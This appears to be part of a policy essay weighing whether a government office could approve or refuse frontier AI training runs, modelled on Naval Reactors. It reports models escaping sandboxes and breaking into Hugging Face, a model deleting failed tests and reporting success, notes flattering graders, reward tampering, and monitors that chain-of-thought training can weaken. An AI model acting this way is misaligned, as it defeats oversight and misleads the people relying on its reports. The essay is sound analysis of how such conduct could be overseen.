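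Naval Reactors' contractors had to include a dissent when someone disagreed, whereas OpenAI assigns someone to write one. OpenAI's approach does not depend on anyone volunteering to object, but an assigned critic may make only a token effort, and an employee still has to feel safe writing a harsh report. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI had just fired all three of them and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. Wang had helped lead the safety-case program. This is one side of a dispute, but if it is accurate, the assigned dissents may not be frank.

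The claims for the later hold points could resemble four that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, agreed in November to examine at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions; strong tests do not bring it out; models have not attempted it during internal use; and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three concern what has already happened in training, testing or use, so nobody could verify them at the start of a run.

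OpenAI has also built something close to a hold point into its computers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system that gives every research job its own identifier. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it must get permission from the system. If someone has stopped the job, the system denies permission and the output ends within 35 seconds. A refusal can therefore take effect without each research team having to obey a letter, although OpenAI controls the system.

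### A constructed run

Larch is a fictional company, and all the numbers in this example are invented. Larch wants to pre-train a model for ninety days and then train it with reinforcement learning for sixty days.

Larch's run plan contains forecasts based on three smaller models. The forecast for text prediction is precise, but the one for hacking says only that the model might solve between 30 and 80 percent of the problems in a standard test. The office cannot narrow that range, so it approves pre-training on condition that Larch protects and contains the model as if it will solve 80 percent. Refusal would have delayed Larch and left some of its computers idle, but there would have been no model to guard.

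Three months later Larch submits its safety case for RL, which claims, among other things, that the environments do not reward cheating. Larch's software has checked 20,000 environments and flagged 1,800 of them. Engineers have repaired 1,200 and dismissed the other 600 warnings as false alarms. The office does not have the staff to examine 20,000 environments, so it picks 60 of the 600 dismissed ones at random and finds that nine do reward cheating. That suggests about 90 bad ones among the 600, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be 50 or 150. The office approves the run with all 600 left out, and Larch may apply to add them after a different group has examined them.

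Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed some environments that its automated monitors had flagged, and flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have.

On day 24 of RL, the monitor detects the model writing flattering notes to the grader in one of every 200 attempts. The approved stopping rule allows one in 1,000, so the run stops automatically. Larch's managers want to continue because scores are rising, but the notes may be causing the rise. Engineers find the first notes in the checkpoint from day 19 and none in the one from day 18. Larch removes forty environments that rewarded the notes and asks to restart from day 18. The office agrees, and Larch loses six days of training plus the time the run was stopped.

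Larch then asks to give the model to 3,000 employees. The office allows 100, with no access to passwords or shared systems. In the second week, an employee notices that the model deleted some failed test results and reported success. None of Larch's tests covered this, so the company writes one that does and finds false reports in four percent of long tasks, compared with one percent for its previous model. The office refuses to approve the release. Larch keeps the base model and applies for another RL run, which returns it to the second hold point.

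A real case would be messier than Larch's, because Larch reports honestly, its monitor works, and every failure produces a number that the office can compare with a limit. No research shows that one flattering note in 1,000 attempts is acceptable and one in 200 is not, so a real office would have to defend limits it had partly guessed, against a company with a lot of money at stake.

### What nobody can calculate in advance

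The main technical objection is that the office would be approving something nobody understands well enough to review. Naval Reactors' engineers had corrosion tests, shielding calculations and a prototype on land. A company proposing a training run cannot offer similar evidence about how the model will behave.

Developers can forecast a large model's average error in predicting text fairly well, because this error falls along a smooth curve as they use more computing power and data. They can train several small models, fit the curve to their results and extend it to the large model. A common measure of the error is perplexity, which is 10 if a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, and lower for a better model. But two models with the same perplexity can differ in how well they hack computers and whether they lie about it, especially if they were trained with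 different reinforcement learning.

Even tests of a finished model can miss serious problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some people use the model again. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic called the subject "unsettled science" and admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment (behavior contrary to what the developers intended) as severe as the incidents revealed.

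A good result for one model also does not guarantee a good one for the next. On September 1 OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far and singled out its tendency to stay within its authorized scope. By the end of the month, the company was shelving Astra's successor, partly because that model did not stay within its scope.

Some of the difficulty comes from the tests themselves. Astra scored 100 percent on a standard test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it made a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Models can also recognize a test and behave differently, whereas a reactor material like zirconium corrodes the same way whether or not it is being tested. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers are to track when models do this and set limits beyond which a run cannot proceed.

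Reactor engineers had bad surprises too. The first *Nautilus* fuel alloy corroded, but the laboratories discovered the problem by leaving samples of the same metal in hot water for longer. An AI developer often cannot reproduce the dangerous conditions this directly, because that would mean giving an untrusted model access to the real internet.

The objection is strongest against a single approval before pre-training, when there is no model to examine. It is weaker later, since OpenAI's tests caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and Anthropic's staff noticed the notes to the reviewer during the run. An office would therefore do better to approve cautiously at the start and save its hardest questions for the checkpoints.

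### Smaller runs as prototypes

OpenAI held back its largest run in August and tested its safeguards in smaller runs, which it used somewhat like prototypes. The comparison is imperfect because the Mark I was a complete submarine plant, whereas a smaller run may produce a model that lacks the ability the office is worried about. For example, a larger model may be able to escape from a sandbox even if a smaller one can't.

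A checkpoint from the large run is a closer match to the model that the containment will have to hold, since it has the same base model and much of the same training. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and the computers that host them, after a safety analysis. However, the company has to begin the run before it can do this test.

Smaller or separate runs may be better at showing what a faulty environment does. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited for reward or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations where another model supplied the results of its actions, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own rewards and to give advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. The model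 had behaved much less badly before this training, so the environments very probably caused the difference.

This is useful evidence for the second hold point because it gives an office a good reason to reject a set of environments before the main run. But Anthropic trained this model on a high concentration of bad environments, so the experiment does not show how many an ordinary run could safely include. Anthropic's released models did much better in the same simulations, yet Claude models had gained access to real systems that summer, so an office should not treat a clean simulation result as proof of safety.

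Companies can turn each failure into a test for the next run. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Anthropic added a task with no permitted solution to its own tests. An office that saw several companies' failures could require all of them to run such tests, but the tests would still mostly check for problems that had already occurred.

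### Approving the containment

An office can answer much of the objection by approving the conditions of a run instead of its result. It may not know whether a model will try to reach the internet, but it can check whether the model has a connection, who would notice an attempt and how quickly they could stop it. Rickover's designers also prepared for failures they could not predict individually, for example by requiring redundant pumps.

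OpenAI argued in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that responsible developers should currently train frontier models without live internet access. It puts its models inside sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real computer) and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape. An office could ask to see the results and refuse a run whose sandbox had an unfixed flaw.

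Monitoring produces numbers that an office could check. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the replay was not a very hard test because the company had already studied the incident. The September escape is better evidence because it was a new event. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

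The stopping rule matters as much as the alert. Under the rule OpenAI described in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the reviewer in September had used the full 30 minutes, the model could have been on the internet for about 45 minutes. That would have been quick enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, but it may be too slow for a more capable model. OpenAI's later guidelines require an automatic pause when nobody answers a priority alert in time. An office could also require a shorter limit for runs with more dangerous tools and test it with an unannounced drill.

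These safeguards are expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. A company might therefore want to monitor less of a run or use a cheaper monitor, and an office would have to decide whether the saving was worth the risk. It could make that decision without predicting exactly what the model would do.

Approving containment still leaves two large problems. One is that the monitor may become less reliable as the model changes. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. If training rewards or punishes that reasoning, the model may learn to hide its real reasons. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. Korbak and colleagues mention that Korbak had worked on finding out why the reasoning of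 Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. An office that approved a monitor on the first day would have to test it again at later checkpoints, and perhaps stop a run because the monitor had become worse, even if the model had done nothing wrong.

The other problem is that containment has to end if anyone is going to use the model. An employee may want it to read company messages or change company code, and a customer may want it to use the internet. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment as it gets wider access. At the last two hold points, the office could still limit the model's tools and require monitoring, but it would also have to judge the model's behavior with tests that missed serious faults in 2026.

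OpenAI later proposed that companies share capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December 1, the company suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model had reached a threshold. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model. The proposal did not specify where the threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass. An office would need both answers before it could refuse a run on those grounds.

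## Whether one office would have the staff, access and power to refuse a run

To set up such an office, a government would first need people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Three public bodies already employ some. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission said the same year that its AI Office had more than 125 people, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and many of the office's duties have little to do with the most capable models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, appears to be smaller, probably with dozens of employees. All three may have grown since the incidents of 2026.

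On these figures, the British institute had about a third as many technical staff as Naval Reactors' headquarters had engineers in 2003. It also has no legal power to stop a company from training a model, so its staff can choose what to study, unlike reviewers who would have to answer every application.

Naval Reactors' budget request for fiscal year 2027 works out at about $243,000 per post, presumably with benefits. The British institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered its most senior researchers about £145,000. AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Some researchers would probably accept less money to have a say in whether a dangerous run goes ahead, just as some of Rickover's engineers stayed for the work. Nonprofits can also raise money for such work. METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, raised commitments of around $71 million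 in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for about 290 posts for one year at Naval Reactors' average.

Keeping people may be harder than hiring them. The oldest of the three public bodies began in 2023, so none of their staff can have worked there for more than a few years, while Rickover's section heads had averaged more than twenty years of service. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 after about a year, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI that June.

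If an AI office trained new graduates for a year or more, as Rickover did, companies would replace some of the models they studied before the training ended. The office would probably also have to hire experienced researchers from those companies, and they would still have friends there and own company shares.

### How many reviewers the work would take

Suppose the office has 300 engineers, as Naval Reactors' headquarters did in 2003, and each works 220 days a year. If they spend half of that time on approvals and the rest on training, site visits, incidents and writing standards, the office has 33,000 reviewer-days a year for approvals. How many approvals that covers depends on several numbers that nobody knows yet, so the table gives a low and a high assumption for each.

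| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 10 |
| Major runs per developer each year | 4 | 12 |
| Decisions per run | 6 | 8 |
| Reviewer-days per decision | 60 | 120 |
| Decisions per year | 144 | 960 |
| Reviewer-days per year | 8,640 | 115,200 |
| Engineers needed | about 80 | about 1,050 |

The low case has six developers because six companies have signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. Each developer begins a major run every quarter, and the office decides at five hold points, one of which covers two checkpoints. Six reviewers spend ten working days on each decision. In the high case, each developer begins a run every month, restarts add two more decisions, and twelve reviewers spend ten days on each decision.

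The low case would use about a quarter of the office's time for approvals, but the high case would need three and a half such offices. A run every month is plausible, because companies already release models quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, a November 2026 post on the blog thezvi, listed five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone. Some of these may share a base model, but each probably had its own reinforcement learning.

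The number of reviewer-days per decision is the weakest assumption. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six was to spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. That is about 500 reviewer-days on one kind of risk. If every decision in the low case took that much work, the office would need about 650 engineers. Apollo's project was a first attempt and covered several stages of development, so a routine review should take less work. Still, thorough reviews of even six companies could overwhelm the office.

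Needing the director's signature would not hold up decisions. In the high case, the office would make about four decisions per working day. Naval Reactors may have sent four or five times as many letters a year in the early 2000s, though most of them presumably dealt with much smaller questions.

### If the work speeds up

The companies' own models may shorten the time between runs. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than one percent in February.

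Anthropic reported both figures about itself, and it used its own models to rate who had led the research. Neither figure measures the speed of development, since a company could write far more code without finishing a better model sooner. An office would need better data to plan its work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

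Naval Reactors once took almost ten months to answer a recommendation about software. In less time than that, Claude's reported share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Even if the company had to wait only ten working days at each hold point, the six waits in the low case would add twelve weeks to a 150-day run, lengthening it by more than half.

Much of this waiting is avoidable. Reviewers could read the test results from one checkpoint while the company trained toward the next, and stop work only if they found a problem. They would need to see the evidence as the company produced it, instead of receiving a finished document.

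### Using AI to review AI

Reviewers could also have AI systems do much of the reading. For 300 engineers to handle the high case, AI would have to save about 71 percent of the labor. That may be possible for some jobs. For example, an AI system could search every training environment for broken graders, and a person could check the ones it flagged.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had so much material to examine that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report's warning that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents'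 work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details.

Omissions are the most worrying of these faults because, while a person can check an error in a summary against the original record, they can't easily notice that an agent has left something out without reading the whole record. AI is therefore more useful for finding problems than for certifying that there are none.

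The office would also have to decide whose AI to use. The most capable models come from the companies it would be reviewing. If reviewers used one OpenAI model to read another's records, the two might have the same flaws because of similar training. In the worst case, the reviewing model might deliberately protect the other one.

The office could run models from two rival companies on government computers and compare their findings, much as Rickover asked Bettis and Knolls to check each other. It could also plant known faults in the records and count how many each model found. A model that missed a third of them would be a poor basis for approval, however convincing its summary was. These precautions are reasonable, but they would take some of the staff time that AI was supposed to save, and a company would be reluctant to let a competitor's model read its secrets, even on a government computer.

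### What became of the September pledges

Outside evaluators had usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm while employees use it internally and because much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Evaluators working inside the company could examine its internal use of the model, its monitoring and its procedures earlier.

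In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators this kind of access, comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five conditions for such work to be credible. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies, the access of a highly privileged employee, control over their own reports, and protection from retaliation. They also wanted companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

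Anthropic's arrangement with its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks stronger. METR had previously reviewed the company's published risk reports mainly from documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like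 access and that METR would publish its results. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator.

OpenAI's version was narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. METR would examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to OpenAI's description on the blog thezvi, METR could choose its own priorities within that run and test the run's checkpoints. An approving office would need that kind of access. But in a footnote reported by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

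*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms given to Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its staff would have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce wrote that this was not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about internal-only models, which an office would most need to judge before release. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

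Access to employees was another problem. Apollo's team could speak freely only with people OpenAI had approved in advance, and had to involve the company before talking substantively with anyone else who approached them. Apollo could publish what it learned from any conversation only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages either (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak with other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

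The two kinds of organization also had different audiences. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and help them debug training. The blogger thezvi thought this looked more like contract work than independent assessment, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

Voluntary access can also affect how frankly evaluators write. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI provided more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring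 companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced what they chose to write and redact.

Naval Reactors' field representatives did not need an invitation, and Rickover could use their reports to stop work. The new evaluators could at most publish a critical report or complain to a company's board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. By early December it was too soon to judge OpenAI's program by its results.

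### What existing powers allow

No major law or policy in the European Union or the United States lets a regulator refuse an ordinary frontier training run before it starts. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

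Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales in the EU or order a recall. Fines can reach three percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with Naval Reactors' old maximum of $100,000 per violation.

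Some of the duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning when the large pre-training run starts, so the Commission could perhaps demand better safeguards during a run. But the developer does not need permission to begin the run, and the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission would have little power over a company that never offered the model in Europe.

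The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027. A board committee could stop a run if the company gave it that authority, but the government could not use the accord to force a stop.

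President Trump's other initiative is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton took the job on October 4 and had 120 days to send Trump recommendations. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says the force's priority is deciding how companies should report incidents and how government and industry should respond. After Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, he told the company to help the affected organizations and prevent it from happening again. He may have considerable informal influence, but he said the government should avoid "holding people back" from developments in AI.

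The force's charter reportedly covers whether the law should require companies to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists the possible consequences of excessive regulation among the force's subjects. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative had no durable strategy authorized by Congress. She has a point, because a president can easily undo a predecessor's executive orders on AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

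States mostly require AI developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Even a compulsory annual audit would mainly show whether a company had followed its own rules during the previous year.

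California also sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge might eventually order the company to change how it trains models, but the order would be based on past conduct, and the judge would have far less technical help than Rickover had.

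| Instrument | Strongest action | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines, sales restrictions, recall | Some duties during training; restrictions once the model is on the market |
| White House accord | A company's own board demands a correction | Whenever the board chooses |
| Super Intelligence Force | Recommendations to the president and informal pressure | So far, mostly after an incident |
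| California and New York laws | Penalties for missing or false disclosures | After a company breaks the rules |

An office could refuse a run in advance only if a new law required approval before training. The law would have to define a run by more than the amount of computation, because a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can change what a model does. It would also have to cover tests and internal use.

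### Companies with customers and shareholders

A new law would give the office the right to refuse a run, but the companies would not depend on the office as Bettis and Knolls depended on Naval Reactors. Anthropic sells to many customers and, by Mowshowitz's account, was due to go public on November 19, 2026. Such a company would lose its own money if the office stopped a run, so it would have a much stronger reason than Westinghouse to appeal a refusal, sue the office or lobby Congress to replace the office's director.

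Shareholders could occasionally help the office. A listed company generally has to disclose serious risks to its business, so it might struggle to keep an important refusal secret. Shareholders might also prefer a delay to another Hugging Face incident. But if a rival had just released a better model, shareholders would probably press the company to continue.

The government also could not replace Anthropic's managers the way it can replace the contractor that runs Bettis and Knolls. The AI companies are more like Argonne or General Electric around 1950, which could survive without Rickover's approval.

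The office could partly make up for this by controlling computing power, much as Rickover took control of the zirconium supply. Frontier runs need large data centers full of specialized chips, which are hard to hide and expensive to replace. A law could forbid data centers from starting large jobs without the office's approval. This would work best where the AI developer rents its computers from another company. If the developer owned the data center, no separate company would check for the approval, so the office would need its own inspectors there or control over part of the software that starts the job.

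### Arguments over a single office

Altman has argued both for and against requiring government approval for powerful AI. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should have an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. He had become more worried about losing to China, though the risks remained.

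The best argument for one office is that it would see every company's failures. A training environment that taught one company's model to cheat may resemble one that another company is about to use. If several agencies each reviewed part of a run, all of them might miss the connection, and companies could blame one agency for a delay caused by another. Rickover opposed splitting up his own program for a similar reason.

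However, signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter wanted several evaluation organizations with different expertise, because any one organization can have blind spots. A single office is compatible with this if it makes the decision and outside groups can publish their own findings. Rickover also listened to competing laboratories before deciding, but he could keep their disagreements secret. An office with power over private companies should have less freedom to do that.

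Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict controls on developing AI could concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to build it. An approving office would also concentrate power in the government. Its director could delay a run by a company that had criticized the president, or approve a friend's run with little scrutiny. Naval Reactors had less opportunity for such favoritism because it did not decide which of several companies could sell a product to the public.

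Congress could reduce the danger by requiring written reasons, a quick appeal to a court and regular reports to both parties. It could also give the director a fixed term and make removal difficult, as it did at Naval Reactors. But that would make it harder for the president to remove a director who is wrong, and judges may know too little about reinforcement learning to tell whether he is. Putting the office under the director of national intelligence would probably be a mistake, since outsiders already struggle to see what AI companies are doing and an intelligence agency would add secrecy.

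Companies might also capture the office and use it against their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to do this by spreading fear. Sacks is hardly neutral, since he had been a technology investor and is now an outside participant in Clayton's task force, but large companies can pay for long safety cases more easily than small ones can. An office could limit this advantage by reviewing only runs above a high capability threshold. Companies can also gain influence over reviewers by controlling their access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A legal right of entry would make reviewers less dependent on the companies, but it wouldn't stop them from favoring companies they hoped to work for later.

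Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the falling cost of training would make licensing impossible to enforce, so society should prepare to defend itself against AI that anyone could build. The objection is weaker for an office that deals only with the most capable models, because so far only a few companies can afford to train them. It would become stronger if dangerous models became cheap to train. Narayanan later signed the letter on embedded evaluators, so he evidently saw some value in closer scrutiny of the largest companies.

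The objection about foreign competitors is the most likely to stop such a law in the United States. Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI development, and an American office could not refuse a run in China. Stopping an American run might give a less careful developer the lead, depending on how long the delay lasted. If an American company was six months ahead, a two-week review would not erase its lead, but several ten-week reviews might. A leading company also loses its lead if a foreign government steals its model, so an office that refused runs with poor security might help to preserve that lead.

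Refusing a run can also leave people less safe, as the delay in approving an emergency procedure may have done for the *Thresher*'s crew. If the office refused to let a company train a safer model, for example, customers might go on using the older one. The office should have to compare the proposed run with what would happen if it refused, not just with a perfectly safe run.

### How the office could lose its authority

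If Congress passed a law in 2027 that gave the office everything it needed, the office's authority could still decline considerably by 2037 without anyone repealing the law.

The most likely cause of capture is a loss of experienced staff. If reviewers stayed for three years on average, the office would replace its whole staff about three times in a decade. A company could repeat an argument the office had rejected in 2029 and find that no reviewer remembered why. Good records would help, as the "Why?" documents did at Naval Reactors, but a new reviewer would still have to find the right one and trust it. Companies could also hire the best reviewers. Banning reviewers from joining a developer for two years after they leave would make capture less likely, but would also discourage some good people from applying.

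Exceptions are another danger. The first company to miss a monitoring requirement might have a good excuse and get a waiver for one run. If its model caused no harm, other companies would ask for the same treatment, and after a few years the office would routinely waive the requirement. NASA's shuttle managers came to accept falling foam in much the same way. The office could set an expiry date for each waiver and publish the number in force, so that outsiders could at least see if waivers were becoming more common.

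Training may also stop fitting the legal definition of a run. Companies might train their models a little every day instead of in separate runs, or divide the training into several smaller runs with separate names. If AI systems were doing most of the research, they might start thousands of experiments that no person had described in a plan. The office would then have to approve the system that chose the experiments, which would be harder than approving any one experiment.

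Training costs could also fall. If the cost of training a model with a given ability halved every year, a run that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $1 million in 2037. The office would then have to monitor thousands of possible developers, or concentrate on the newest models and stop guarding against older dangers. Raising the threshold each year would keep the workload manageable, but the models this exempted would not be less dangerous just because better ones existed.

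Finally, the office could lose funding and staff because it had succeeded. After ten years without a disaster, companies would point to the cost of its reviews, and the office would have trouble proving that any particular refusal had prevented anything. Congress might keep the law but cut the budget by a few percent a year. If staffing fell with the budget, cuts of five percent a year would reduce an office of 300 engineers to about 180 after a decade, probably with more runs to review.
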